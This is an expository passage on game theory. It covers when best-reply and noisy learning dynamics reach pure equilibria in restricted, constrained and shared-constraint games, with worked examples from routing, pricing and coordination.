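### An equilibrium in every restricted game

Games with a potential are weakly acyclic and have a pure equilibrium in every restricted game. If having a pure equilibrium in every restricted game always implied weak acyclicity, one could infer where play leads from the existence of equilibria alone. Yamamori and Takahashi prove that this implication holds for two agents, even if they use only best replies.

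When one of the two agents has only two strategies, best replies can reach a pure equilibrium if the full game has one. Suppose agent 1 has two strategies and the best replies form a loop. Both agents must move in a loop, so agent 1 plays both of its strategies, including its equilibrium strategy. While agent 1 is playing that strategy, agent 2 must move, or agent 1 would have no reason to change again. Agent 2's equilibrium strategy is a best reply at that point, and choosing it ends the loop.

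The implication fails with three agents, even if each has just two strategies. In an example from Fabrikant and colleagues, each agent chooses 0 or 1, so a profile is three digits. The only pure equilibrium is 000, where each agent gets 2. At 111 each gets 0. The other six profiles form a loop.

| Profile | Payoffs | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|
| 010 | 1, 2, 2 | Agent 1 |
| 110 | 2, 1, 2 | Agent 2 |
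| 100 | 2, 2, 1 | Agent 3 |
| 101 | 1, 2, 2 | Agent 1 |
| 001 | 2, 1, 2 | Agent 2 |
| 011 | 2, 2, 1 | Agent 3 |

Three of these profiles are a single switch away from 000, but the agent that would have to switch already gets 2 and would gain nothing by switching. At 010, for example, agent 2 could raise agent 1's payoff by playing 0, without lowering its own. Since agents move only to improve their own payoffs, play never leaves the loop. Allowing any better reply, instead of only best replies, doesn't help, because each agent has only one alternative.

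Taking any strategy away from any agent stops the loop. For example, if agent 1 can play only 1, play stops at 101, where agent 1 would like to switch to 0 but can't. Every restricted game therefore has an equilibrium, but the agents may never settle in the full game.

This example depends on ties between payoffs. Fabrikant and colleagues determine the sizes of game for which having an equilibrium in every restricted game is enough to ensure that best replies can reach one.

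| Game | Does an equilibrium in every restricted game guarantee weak acyclicity? |
|---|---|
| Two agents | Yes |
| Three agents, ties allowed | No, even with two strategies each |
| Three agents, no ties, one with two strategies and another with two or three | Yes |
| Three agents, no ties, any larger size | No |
| Four or more agents | No, even with two strategies each and no ties |

In the larger counterexamples without ties, profiles with low payoffs separate the loop from the equilibrium. In one with three strategies per agent, each agent gets 5 at the equilibrium and 4 or 5 on the loop, but no agent gets more than 2 at any other profile. Agents on the loop won't move to these other profiles, although a few moves through them would take all three agents to the equilibrium.

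### Why extra equilibria can hurt

Fabrikant and colleagues prove that if every restricted game has exactly one pure equilibrium, the full game is weakly acyclic, even if agents use only best replies. They use induction on the size of the game, assuming that the claim holds for every smaller game. They call the full game's equilibrium *e*, start at an arbitrary profile, and collect all the strategies that agents use on any best-reply path from there.

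If the collection includes every strategy in *e*, then some path reaches a profile where an agent with more than one strategy is playing its part of *e*. With that agent's strategy fixed, the others play a smaller game whose only equilibrium is *e*, so their best replies can lead them to *e*. These moves are also best replies in the full game, because the others' strategy sets have not changed.

Now suppose the collection lacks some strategy in *e*. The collected strategies form a smaller game with a single equilibrium *f*, which best replies can reach from the start. Since *e* is the full game's only equilibrium, some agent at *f* can gain by switching to a best reply. That best reply is on a path from the start, so it is in the collection. But then *f* can't be an equilibrium of the smaller game, so this case is impossible.

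The three-agent loop shows what can go wrong when a smaller game has more than one equilibrium. If agent 1 stays at 0, the other two agents play a smaller game with two equilibria, 000 and 010. From 001, their best replies take them through 011 to 010, where they stop. Agent 1's payoff there is only 1, so it switches from 0 to 1 once it is free to move, and the loop continues. If 000 had been the smaller game's only equilibrium, the other two agents would have reached it.

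The condition covers some games that have neither a potential nor a solution by repeated deletion, and Milchtaich gives an example with three agents. But it excludes most coordination games because they have more than one pure equilibrium. The stag hunt has two, as does any game in which two agents could settle on either of two conventions. For these games, a potential or the two-agent theorem is more promising.

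### A routing loop that a broken link can start

The internet consists of many separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol to choose routes through one another. Fabrikant and colleagues model this with three nodes, 1, 2 and 3, that send traffic to a destination *d*. Each node chooses only the next node on its route, and in this simplified model it can see what the others have chosen. The label 132*d* means the route from node 1 through nodes 3 and 2 to *d*. The nodes rank their routes as follows.

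| Node | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132*d* | 1*d* | 13*d* |
| 2 | 213*d* | 2*d* | 21*d* |
| 3 | 321*d* | 3*d* | 32*d* |

Any other route is as bad as no route. In the only pure equilibrium, every node sends its traffic straight to *d*. Each node prefers a particular longer route, but that route is available only while the next node along it is using its own third choice.

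Best replies can go round the following loop, in which the last switch leads back to the first row.

| Routes in use | Switch that continues the loop | Switch that ends it |
|---|---|---|
| 1*d*, 2*d*, 32*d* | Node 1, to 132*d* | Node 3, to 3*d* |
| 132*d*, 2*d*, 32*d* | Node 3, to 3*d* | None |
| 13*d*, 2*d*, 3*d* | Node 2, to 213*d* | Node 1, to 1*d* |
| 13*d*, 213*d*, 3*d* | Node 1, to 1*d* | None |
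| 1*d*, 21*d*, 3*d* | Node 3, to 321*d* | Node 2, to 2*d* |
| 1*d*, 21*d*, 321*d* | Node 2, to 2*d* | None |

A switch by one node can change another node's route. When node 3 switches to 3*d* in the second row, for example, node 1's traffic still goes to node 3 but now continues straight to *d*, so node 1 drops from its first choice to its third.

A temporary restriction can start the loop. Suppose all three nodes are at the equilibrium and the link from node 2 to *d* fails. Node 2 switches to 21*d*, and node 3 can then have its first choice, 321*d*. The network settles at an equilibrium of the restricted game. When the link comes back, node 2 returns to 2*d*, which leaves node 3 with 32*d*. This is the first row of the table. If node 3 moves next, it returns to 3*d* and restores the original equilibrium. If node 1 moves next, it takes 132*d* and the nodes enter the loop, even though all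 their original strategies are available again.

The nodes can stay in the loop forever if the wrong one always moves first, but they probably won't if the order is random. In every other row, two nodes can gain by switching, and a switch by one of them ends the loop. If each is equally likely to move, play that starts in the first row reaches the equilibrium after three switches on average. For this reason, Fabrikant and colleagues consider weak acyclicity the realistic standard of convergence for most distributed systems.

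### Fixed and random turns

Taking turns at random rather than in a fixed rotation makes a large difference in games in general. As noted in the first section, agents who move in a fixed rotation almost never reach a pure equilibrium in large random games. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* shows that, for *n* > 2 agents, the probability that they reach one is at most 6*n*√(log *q*)/√*q*, where *q* is the smallest number of combinations of the others' strategies that any agent can face. With 40 agents and two strategies each, *q* is 2<sup>39</sup>, and the bound is below 0.2 per cent.

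When agents move in a fixed rotation, an agent that faces a combination it has faced before replies as it did then, and so does everyone after it, so play repeats forever. This tends to happen after on the order of √*q* rounds. Until then, each move has about a 1/*q* chance of reaching an equilibrium, so the overall chance of reaching one is on the order of 1/√*q*.

Turn orders between the two extremes give intermediate results. In simulations with three agents, play reached equilibrium more often when the repeated sequence of turns was longer and more irregular, but it also took longer to get there.

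When that paper appeared, the claim for random turns had been proved only for agents with two strategies each. For agents with more strategies, it rested on simulations. In *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023) prove a stronger property for games with many agents. They call a game connected if best replies can lead from every non-equilibrium profile to every pure equilibrium. Among games without ties that have a pure equilibrium, the share that are not connected shrinks exponentially as the number of agents grows, provided the agents have few enough strategies.

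The 2026 paper covers agents with many strategies. When the number of strategies is very large, about 1.3 per cent of games with a pure equilibrium are not connected if there are three agents, and about 0.002 per cent if there are four. The share falls to zero as the number of agents grows, however many strategies they have.

No simple rule can work in all the remaining games as well. Hart and Mas-Colell proved this for rules under which an agent considers only its own preferences and the last profile played. Johnston and colleagues explain the result with a loop of profiles, at each of which exactly one agent can gain. The other agents must stay put because they don't know that agent's preferences. If it could not gain, the profile would be an equilibrium, which they must not leave. Play therefore follows the loop forever, even if an equilibrium exists elsewhere.

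Most of these well-connected games can lose all their pure equilibria when strategies are deleted. To show that potentials are rare, Johnston and colleagues hold all but two agents fixed and look for loops between the remaining two. If those two have two strategies each, there are 16 equally likely patterns of preference, 2 of which are matching pennies. With ten agents who have two strategies each, there are 256 ways to fix the other eight. The chance that none of them leaves matching pennies is (7/8)<sup>256</sup>, less than one in 10<sup>14</sup>. Almost every such game therefore has a restricted game without a pure equilibrium, even though best replies in random order nearly always reach one in the full game. These figures assume that every pattern of preferences is equally likely, which may not be true of games from real applications.

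### When several agents may move at once

Agents without a common clock may move one at a time at some steps and together at others. Jaggard, Schapira and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing*, prove that if best replies are unique and a game has two or more pure equilibria, some schedule of moves keeps the agents from ever settling. Every agent keeps getting turns under this schedule, and any number of agents may move in the same step.

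The general theorem covers more than best replies. It assumes that each agent has finitely many actions and reacts by a fixed, deterministic rule. The rule may depend on the time and a limited number of recent profiles, but not on the agent's own actions. If play can settle in more than one place under such rules, then it never settles from some starting point under some fair timing.

The proof shows that an adversary who controls the timing can give every agent endless turns while keeping the outcome undecided. A situation is decided if play will end at the same profile under every fair timing. Suppose two decided situations differ only in one agent's action. If that agent moves next, it makes the same choice in both, because its rule ignores its own action. The two situations are then identical, so they must have the same outcome. Any starting profile can be turned into any other by changing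 one agent's action at a time, so if all starting profiles were decided, they would all have the same outcome. This contradicts the assumption that there are several outcomes, so at least one starting profile is undecided. A similar argument shows that from any undecided situation, any chosen agent can get a turn at some later point with the situation still undecided. The adversary can repeat this for each agent in turn, forever.

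In the stag hunt, best-replying players can alternate endlessly between (Stag, Hare) and (Hare, Stag). The same can happen in a social network where people adopt technology X if at least half of their friends use it and technology Y otherwise. Everyone using X is stable, and so is everyone using Y, so in any network with at least one friendship, some timing of their choices keeps people switching forever.

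Both conditions on the rules matter. An agent that always repeats its last action violates the condition against using that action, and it settles whichever action it starts with. To show the need for limited memory, Jaggard and colleagues describe two agents that choose between *a* and *b*. Agent 2 copies agent 1. Agent 1 plays *b* if it has ever seen agent 2 change from *a* to *b*, and otherwise plays *a*. The two always end up both playing *a* or both playing *b*.

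The theorem is consistent with the results for agents who take turns, because its bad timings may require simultaneous moves. It also allows success with probability 1. Suppose each agent plays a best reply with some fixed probability in each round and otherwise keeps its strategy. As Johnston and colleagues recall from earlier work by Young, these agents almost surely reach a pure equilibrium in every game that is weakly acyclic under best replies. Although they sometimes move together, they eventually happen to move one at a time along a path to an equilibrium. Agents that make occasional mistakes can escape in another way, described in the next section.

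A restriction that leaves only one equilibrium removes this obstacle. For example, if one stag hunter can no longer choose Hare, the other's best reply is always Stag, so both end up choosing Stag whatever the timing of their moves. But having a single equilibrium does not guarantee in general that best replies will reach it. The routing network has only one equilibrium, and best replies there can loop even when agents move one at a time.

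### Checking a game in advance

In large games, the improvement graph is too big for a designer to search for profiles with no path to an equilibrium. The problem can remain hard even when the payoffs have a short description. Mirrokni and Skopalik (2009) study several families of such games, including congestion games, in which agents share resources such as roads. For most of these families, it is PSPACE-complete to tell whether best replies can get stuck in a set of several profiles. A game is weakly acyclic under best replies exactly when it has no such set.

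PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though possibly only in an enormous amount of time. Its hardest problems, called PSPACE-complete, are at least as hard as deciding whether a colour game on a directed graph has an equilibrium, which is NP-complete. One can prove that a colour game has an equilibrium by naming one, but Fabrikant and colleagues point out that there is no hope of a similarly short proof for weak acyclicity in general.

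Deciding whether agents will settle under every fair timing is no easier. Jaggard and colleagues prove that this problem is also PSPACE-complete when the agents' rules have short descriptions, and they cite a later proof that it remains so when each rule ignores its agent's own last action, as best replies do. If each agent knows only its own rule, determining whether *n* agents with two actions each will always settle can require them to exchange a number of bits proportional to 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

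Testing whether every restricted game has a single equilibrium is in a lower complexity class, but Fabrikant and colleagues know of no efficient general method for that either. They suggest looking for an efficient method for particular families of games.

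## Agents that compare only a few strategies at a time

Agents that look through only part of their strategy sets before each move can stop too early, while agents that look through the whole set may never stop. For example, a robot may be able to work in any cell of a grid but reach only the neighbouring cells in one move, so its constrained action set changes as it moves. *Binary Log-Linear Learning with Stochastic Communication Links* (Muralidharan, Yan and Mostofi, 2014) defines a best-reply process for such agents.

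On each turn, a randomly chosen agent draws one trial action at random from its constrained action set. It then plays either the trial action or its current one, whichever gives the higher payoff against what the others are playing.

Suppose three positions in a row give an agent payoffs of 3, 1 and 5 against its partner's current action. An unrestricted agent would move straight to the third position. An agent that moves one step at a time can't get there from the first, because it can only try the second, where the payoff is 1. If it starts at the second, it tries the first or the third with equal probability and stays there, so it ends up with 3 half the time.

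If the partner also has no reason to move, play stops at that profile, although it is not an equilibrium of the full game. This can happen even in potential games.

### Noisy replies

An agent that sometimes makes mistakes can get past the low-payoff position in the middle. Log-linear learning, which Blume introduced in 1993, includes such mistakes in its revision rule. At each step, one randomly selected agent revises its action, choosing each action *a* with the following probability, where *u*(*a*) is the agent's payoff from *a* given the others' current actions.

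probability of *a* = e<sup>*u*(*a*)/τ</sup> ÷ (sum of e<sup>*u*(*b*)/τ</sup> over all the agent's actions *b*)

When the temperature τ is high, the agent chooses almost at random, and when it is near zero, the agent almost always plays a best reply. With payoffs of 3, 1 and 5 and a temperature of 1, an agent that can reach all three positions chooses them with probabilities of 11.7, 1.6 and 86.7 per cent. At a temperature of 0.5, it chooses the third position 98.2 per cent of the time.

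The rule favours the profile with the highest potential if the potential changes by exactly the amount the moving agent gains. When two profiles differ only in one agent's action, the sum in the formula is the same at both, because the agent compares the same actions against the same choices by others. A move from one profile to the other is therefore e<sup>*g*/τ</sup> times as likely as the move back, where *g* is the agent's gain and so also the rise in potential. Moves in the two directions balance when each profile's share of the time is proportional to e<sup>potential/τ</sup>. As the temperature falls towards zero, the agents spend nearly all their time at the profiles with the highest potential.

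The potential given earlier for the stag hunt has this property. It is 3 when both hunters choose hare, 1 when both choose stag and 0 otherwise. At a temperature of 0.5, both hunt hare 97.7 per cent of the time and both hunt stag only 1.8 per cent of the time, even though they get a higher payoff when both hunt stag.

### How constrained action sets change the result

The argument holds only if the agent compares the same actions at both profiles. If it can see only neighbouring positions, the sums in the formula differ and do not cancel. Hasanbeig and Pavel (2018), in *From Game-theoretic Multi-agent Log-Linear Learning to Reinforcement Learning*, warn that agents may then become trapped, and that noisy play may favour profiles that do not maximise the potential.

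For example, in a small game, agent 1 has three positions in a row and can move only one step at a time, while agent 2 chooses freely between L and R. Both agents receive the payoff in the table, so this payoff is also a potential for the game.

| | Agent 2 plays L | Agent 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 at position 1** | 6 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 at position 2** | 3 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 at position 3** | 3 | 7 |

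The pure equilibria are (1, L), with a payoff of 6, and (3, R), with a payoff of 7. If agent 1 could jump to any position, play under log-linear learning at a temperature of 0.5 would spend 88 per cent of the time at (3, R) and 12 per cent at (1, L). If agent 1 applies the same formula only to the positions within reach, play instead spends about 93 per cent of the time at (1, L) and 7 per cent at (3, R).

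This happens because the better equilibrium, (3, R), has become easier to leave. Agent 2 only has to slip from R to L, a payoff loss of 4. Positions 3 and 2 then both give agent 1 a payoff of 3, so it can move to position 2 without any further mistake, and from there it moves to position 1. To return, agent 1 must first slip from position 1 to position 2, a loss of 3. It must then choose position 3 over position 1, which is still in view and gives 3 more. The two mistakes have a total loss of 6, and every other route from (1, L) to (3, R) has at least as large a loss. Since the chance of a mistake with payoff loss *c* is roughly e<sup>−*c*/τ</sup>, leaving the better equilibrium becomes increasingly likely relative to returning to it as the temperature τ falls.

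### One trial action at a time

Binary log-linear learning restores the result. The agent draws one trial action at random from its constrained action set and applies the formula to only the trial action and its current one. In the example, an agent at position 2 that draws position 3 compares two payoffs of 3 and moves with probability 1/2, regardless of the payoff at position 1. Leaving (1, L) now requires giving up only 3 in payoff, while leaving (3, R) still requires giving up 4. At a temperature of 0.5, the shares return to about 88 per cent for (3, R) and 12 per cent for (1, L).

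Marden and Shamma (2012) proved that under this rule, play in a potential game concentrates on the profiles with the highest potential as the temperature falls to zero. As Muralidharan and colleagues state the theorem, the constrained action sets must meet two conditions. Reachability means that an agent can get from any of its actions to any other through a sequence of allowed moves. Reversibility means that if an agent can move from one action to another, it can also move directly back.

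Without reachability, the outcome can depend on where the agents start. If a wall divides a robot's grid into two rooms, the robot never finds a better position in the other room, however noisy its choices are.

If moves cannot be reversed, an agent can spend most of its time at a position that is not the best one, even when it can reach every position. Suppose a single agent cycles through three positions with payoffs of 5, 4 and 0, and at each can only stay or move to the next. At a temperature of 0.5, an agent at the first position that considers moving does so 12 per cent of the time, since its payoff would fall by only 1. At the second position its payoff would fall by 4, and it moves only 0.03 per cent of the time. It therefore spends 99.7 per cent of its time at the position with a payoff of 4. How long it stays at a position depends on the payoff at the next one, and it cannot go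 directly from 4 back to 5.

Robots also need to know what the others are doing, and radio links lose messages. Muralidharan and colleagues give a condition on the links under which play still favours the highest potential. A lost message may make a harmful move look harmless, so the loss must be no more likely than the robot making that move with full information. Suppose a move lowers a robot's payoff by 3 but appears to leave it unchanged when one message is missing. The condition then requires that link to work at least 99.75 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and 99.9994 per cent at 0.25. Lowering the temperature without also improving the links can therefore be counterproductive, because lost messages become the main source of mistakes.

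### Time and simultaneous moves

Lowering the temperature makes play favour the maximum of the potential more strongly, but agents take longer to leave other equilibria. *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives the first general upper bound on the time ordinary log-linear learning needs to bring the expected potential within ε of its maximum. For a fixed game, this bound grows as a power of 1/ε, whereas earlier bounds for special classes of game grew exponentially in 1/ε. The bound grows exponentially with the number of agents, which Maddux and colleagues note is unavoidable in general because finding a near-maximum of an arbitrary potential is as hard as the NP-complete problems in the section on colour games. With interchangeable agents, the bound grows only polynomially in their number.

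The guarantee is very loose even for small games. Suppose two agents have four actions each, the potential runs from 0 to 1, and the best profile beats all others by 0.1. For an expected potential within 0.1 of the maximum, the formula gives more than 10<sup>114</sup> rounds. This is a worst-case upper bound and is a poor guide to how long a typical game takes. Maddux and colleagues prove a similar bound for binary log-linear learning, which interests them because an agent needs to know only two payoffs per round.

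Letting agents move simultaneously could save time, but doing so without any rule can change which profiles noisy play favours. Hasanbeig and Pavel combine simultaneous moves with constrained action sets. In each round, a random group of agents becomes active, and each member draws a trial action from those within its reach. Each member then compares its current payoff with the payoff it would get if everyone in the group switched to their trial actions.

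In *Priority Based Synchronization for Faster Learning in Games*, Koochakzadeh and Yazıcıoğlu (2022) let agents move in the same round only if their moves don't affect one another's payoffs or available actions. Each agent that wants to move draws a random priority number and moves only if its number is the highest among the agents it could affect or that could affect it. Robots in distant parts of a field can therefore move simultaneously, but two neighbours can't. Koochakzadeh and Yazıcıoğlu prove that this doesn't change which profiles are favoured as the noise vanishes. It also sped up learning in their simulation of a coverage problem.

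The setting is a constrained potential game, in which the actions available to an agent may depend on every agent's current action, including its own. The change in the potential has to match an agent's gain only for moves the constraints allow, so a game can qualify even if no potential would work for every move in the unconstrained game.

### Learning from payoffs alone

Log-linear learning requires an agent to know an action's payoff before playing it. Bravo and Faure (2013), in *Reinforcement learning with restrictions on the action set*, study two agents that know neither their own payoff functions nor each other's actions. Each agent observes only the payoff it has just received, and its current action limits what it can play next.

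Their rule builds on fictitious play, in which each agent plays a best reply to the frequencies of the other's past actions. Benaïm and Raimond had already developed a version called Markovian fictitious play for agents that can move only to certain actions from their current one. These agents still know the game and see each other's actions. Play converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games and potential games, provided the agents can explore their action sets well enough.

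Bravo and Faure's agents replace this knowledge with a running estimate of each action's average payoff. An agent draws a trial action from those it can reach. If the trial action's estimate is at least as high as the current action's, the agent switches. If it is lower by *d*, the agent switches with probability e<sup>−β*d*</sup>, where β rises over time, so switches to actions with lower estimates become rarer. After each round, the agent moves its estimate for the action it just played towards the payoff it received. The adjustment is larger for actions that the rule rarely selects.

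If β rises too fast, an agent can get stuck on the wrong side of a poor position. In the earlier example, the agent is at a position with payoff 3, next to one with payoff 1. If its estimates are correct and β equals *c* times the natural logarithm of the round number *n*, it accepts the bad move in round *n* with probability *n*<sup>−2*c*</sup>. For *c* up to 1/2, these probabilities add up to infinity, so the agent keeps crossing the poor position from time to time. For larger *c*, the sum is finite and the agent eventually stops crossing, possibly while it is on the wrong side. Bravo and Faure therefore let β grow without limit but more slowly than any fixed multiple of log *n*, which prevents this whatever the payoffs are.

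The frequencies of play provably converge to the set of equilibria in three classes of two-agent game: zero-sum games, games with a potential, and games where at least one agent has only two actions. In zero-sum games, the average payoffs also converge to the value of the game, which is what each side can secure on average by playing well. In games with a potential, the frequencies approach a set of equilibria that all have the same potential, though not necessarily the highest in the game. Binary log-linear learning gives a stronger guarantee in these games but requires more knowledge.

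The results concern frequencies because an agent with restricted moves can't always play the equilibrium mixture in a given round. In one of Bravo and Faure's examples, the agents play rock-paper-scissors but can't go directly from rock to paper or from paper to rock. An agent that has just played rock therefore can't play the equilibrium mixture, which gives each action probability 1/3, in the next round. If the agents chose at random among the allowed moves, they would play scissors 3/7 of the time and each of the other two 2/7. The learning rule corrects for this, and the frequencies approach 1/3 each. Bravo and Faure ran their simulations for up to 500,000 rounds.

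### Testing a random few strategies

An agent may also choose the alternatives it compares at random, regardless of its current strategy. *Stability for Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo, 2019) studies large populations whose members meet at random to play a game. From time to time, an agent tests its current strategy and a few others chosen at random, playing each one a fixed number of times against new opponents. It then adopts the strategy with the highest total payoff. The agent doesn't need to know the payoffs, or even that it is playing a game.

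If everyone plays a strict equilibrium, the equilibrium strategy does best in every test, so nobody switches. Such an equilibrium also survives small disturbances under very weak assumptions when agents know what the population is doing, but it may not when they rely on tests.

In an example that Sandholm and colleagues take from Osborne and Rubinstein, firms charge a low, middle or high price. The table gives the payoff to the firm that chooses the row.

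| | Opponent charges Low | Opponent charges Middle | Opponent charges High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| **Middle** | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| **High** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Everyone charging Low is a strict equilibrium. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 firms charge Middle, 100 charge High, and the rest charge Low. Every firm revises its price once. To do so, it tests its current price and one of the other two, once each, and breaks ties at random. The table shows the approximate results.

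| Firms that revise | What they compare | Number that end at Middle | Number that end at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,850 that charge Low | Low and Middle | 145 | 0 |
| 4,850 that charge Low | Low and High | 0 | 50 |
| 150 that charge Middle or High | Their own price and Low | Very few | Very few |
| 150 that charge Middle or High | Middle and High | 75 | 75 |

The numbers of firms charging Middle and High rise to about 220 and 125, so the population moves away from the equilibrium. Luck misleads the firms in the first two rows. A firm that tests Middle against one of the 300 deviating firms earns 3 or 6, while its test of Low usually earns 2. The firms in the last row never test Low because of the restriction, so they compare two prices that both earn 0 against almost everyone, and half of them end up at each. Sandholm and colleagues find that, under this rule, the equilibrium is unstable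 and a stable mixture of prices exists.

Osborne and Rubinstein proved that if each firm tests all three prices once, the population can stay only in the state where everyone charges Low. No firm can then overlook Low. However, testing every price twice makes this equilibrium unstable again. Two tests of Low against firms that charge Low earn a total of 4, but two tests of High earn 5 if just one of the two opponents charges High, and testing twice doubles the chance of meeting such an opponent. With enough tests of each strategy, the effects of chance encounters average out and every strict equilibrium is stable.

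Agents that compare only a few strategies may even keep playing one that is always worse than another. In a second example from Sandholm and colleagues, one strategy always earns 1 and another always earns 2. A third earns 0 against itself and 2 otherwise. If agents test two strategies once each and settle ties at random, about 5 per cent of the population continues to play the strategy that earns 1. These agents compared it only with the third strategy, which earned 0 in that test. If everyone tested all three strategies, nobody would choose the one that earns 1.

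### Leaving a poor convention

In coordination games, unstable equilibria can be an advantage. Suppose two agents earn 1, 2 or 5 each if they match on the first, second or third convention, and nothing if they don't match. Everyone using the first convention is a strict equilibrium, but a population that tests strategies may abandon it.

*Stability of strict equilibria in best experienced payoff dynamics* (Izquierdo and Izquierdo, 2022) gives conditions that determine when this happens. Suppose nearly everyone uses the first convention and a small fraction *x* uses the third. If an agent tests each convention three times, the first earns 3, while the third earns 5 if one of its three opponents uses it, which has a probability of about 3*x*. If agents test all the conventions, about 3*x* of them adopt the third, and its use grows. If they test only one alternative, they test the third convention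 half the time, so about 1.5*x* adopt it, and its use still grows but more slowly.

With two tests of each convention, the corresponding figures are 2*x* and *x*. Agents that test every alternative still leave the first convention, but the condition no longer guarantees that agents that test only one will leave. With more than five tests, the first convention earns at least 6, so a single lucky meeting isn't enough to make agents switch, and a population that tests every alternative stays with the first convention. Comparing fewer strategies therefore narrows the range in which agents are sure to leave the worst convention.

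The same mechanism can destroy a good convention. In the minimum-effort game, each member of a group chooses an effort level. Each member's payoff increases with the group's lowest effort and decreases with the member's own effort. If everyone gains when all raise their effort equally, any effort level shared by all members is a strict equilibrium, and the highest one is best for all.

Izquierdo and Izquierdo find that when agents test every effort level once, the highest common effort is stable in pairs but unstable in larger groups. An agent with more partners is more likely to meet one who makes little effort when it tests high effort, and one such partner is enough to spoil the result. If agents test only some of the levels, the highest common effort is still certain to be unstable when a group has more members than there are effort levels.

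Izquierdo and Izquierdo compare this with experiments by Van Huyck and colleagues (1990), in which people chose among seven effort levels. Pairs tended towards the highest effort, but in groups of about 15, most people approached the lowest within ten periods. When the experimenters made effort free, nearly everyone in the large groups chose the highest level in almost every period.

The model reproduces the effect of group size, but the comparison is imperfect because the model's agents meet new partners in each test, while the experimental groups stayed together. When Van Huyck and colleagues re-paired people after every period, which is closer to the model, they found no stable pattern. Izquierdo and Izquierdo themselves expect that other factors played a part in the experiments.

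### Sampling the other agents

Agents with limited information may instead know all their payoffs and compare all their strategies, but see only a few of the others' actions. In *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination*, which the first section mentioned for its result on unequal samples, each new agent observes the actions of some random members of the population, plays the best reply to that sample and keeps to it.

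Suppose two agents earn 1.5 each if both play *a*, 1 each if both play *b* and nothing otherwise. Each new agent sees a sample of two actions and plays *a* if at least one of them is *a*. When a fraction *p* of the population plays *a*, a new agent plays *a* with probability *p*(2 − *p*), which is greater than *p*, so *a* spreads until everyone plays it. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* proves that miscoordination is never stable if all agents have samples of the same size and that size is more than one.

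Now suppose that 55 per cent of new agents see two actions and the rest see very large samples. Agents with large samples play *b* as long as *p*, the share of the population that plays *a*, is below 40 per cent. The share of new agents that play *a* is then 0.55*p*(2 − *p*), which equals *p* when *p* is 2/11, or about 18 per cent. If *p* rises to 25 per cent, only 24 per cent of new agents play *a*, so *p* falls again. If *p* drops to 10 per cent, slightly more than 10 per cent of new agents play *a*, so it recovers. About 30 per cent of meetings therefore continue to end in a mismatch indefinitely.

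Mismatches can be even more common if two populations prefer different outcomes. In one of the paper's examples, agents from each population meet agents from the other, and each side earns 20 times as much from its preferred outcome as from the alternative. Half the agents on each side see 3 actions and half see 1,000. In one stable state, 77 per cent of one population and 23 per cent of the other play the first action, and 65 per cent of meetings end in a mismatch.

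The populations can settle into more than one state, depending on where they start. But if each side's preferred outcome is worth 5 times the alternative, and half the agents see one action and half see five, the populations reach one with 53 per cent mismatches from almost any starting point.

These states are typically not equilibria of the game, because many agents with small samples would earn more by switching. The paper suggests that such agents persist in markets where newcomers keep arriving, such as housing markets where first-time buyers deal with experienced investors. Similar miscoordination appears when agents see everything but reply with noise. If all agents are equally noisy, miscoordination is stable only when the noise is implausibly high, but moderate noise is enough if some agents are much noisier than others.

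## Constraints that tie one agent's options to another's choice

Unlike the limits in the last section, which depended only on what the agent was doing, an agent's options may also depend on what the others choose, as in the first section's field with a single hare. Two factories under a joint emissions limit, for instance, can each emit only what the other leaves over.

An agent's feasible set contains the strategies it may use, given what the others are doing. In a generalized Nash equilibrium, every agent's strategy is in its feasible set, and no agent would get a higher payoff by switching to another strategy in its own set. Gérard Debreu introduced games with such feasible sets in 1952. *Topology of the Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problem* (2025) traces their use in economics to a 1954 paper by Arrow and Debreu, who called them abstract economies.

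### A better outcome that neither agent can reach alone

Suppose two agents each choose A or B. They earn 1 each if both choose A and 2 each if both choose B, and a rule requires them to make the same choice. At (A, A), neither can switch to B while the other plays A. Each has only one feasible strategy, so each is playing a best reply. They therefore stay at (A, A), although both would earn twice as much at (B, B).

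The rule can also make (A, A) an equilibrium when it otherwise would not be one. If the agents could mismatch and earned 1.5 each when they did, one would switch from A to B and the other would follow, so (B, B) would be the only pure equilibrium.

Without the rule, (A, A) would still be an equilibrium if a mismatch had a payoff of zero. But agents using log-linear learning would sometimes leave it by mistake, and at low temperatures they would spend nearly all their time at (B, B). The rule prevents them from leaving (A, A), because even mistaken moves must be permitted. The game is a constrained potential game in the sense of Koochakzadeh and Yazıcıoğlu, with a potential of 1 at (A, A) and 2 at (B, B), but no sequence of permitted moves by one agent at a time connects the two.

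### Dividing a shared capacity

In a second example, two agents share a capacity of 1, and each earns the amount it takes. If agent 2 takes 0.3, agent 1's best reply is to take 0.7. Every division that uses the whole capacity is an equilibrium, because neither agent can take more unless the other takes less. If both start at zero and move in turn, the first mover takes everything, leaving nothing for the second.

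If the two agents start at zero and move simultaneously, each takes the full capacity of 1, and together they use twice the capacity. Each choice is feasible given the other agent's previous choice of zero, but the two are not feasible together. Each agent then sees that the other has left nothing and drops to zero, and the cycle repeats.

The division affects the total payoff if the agents value the capacity differently or if each additional unit is worth less to them than the last. Suppose an agent that takes *x* earns 2*x* − *x*². It still wants as much as it can get, up to 1, and every full division is still an equilibrium. Equal shares give each agent 0.75, for a total of 1.5, but the total is only 1 if one agent takes everything.

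### What Rosen's conditions guarantee

Rosen (1965) proved in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* that games with a shared constraint have an equilibrium under two main conditions. First, each agent's payoff is concave in its own strategy, so further increases in the strategy never bring larger gains than earlier ones. Second, the set of allowed profiles is convex, so any profile on a straight line between two allowed profiles is also allowed. The capacity game meets both.

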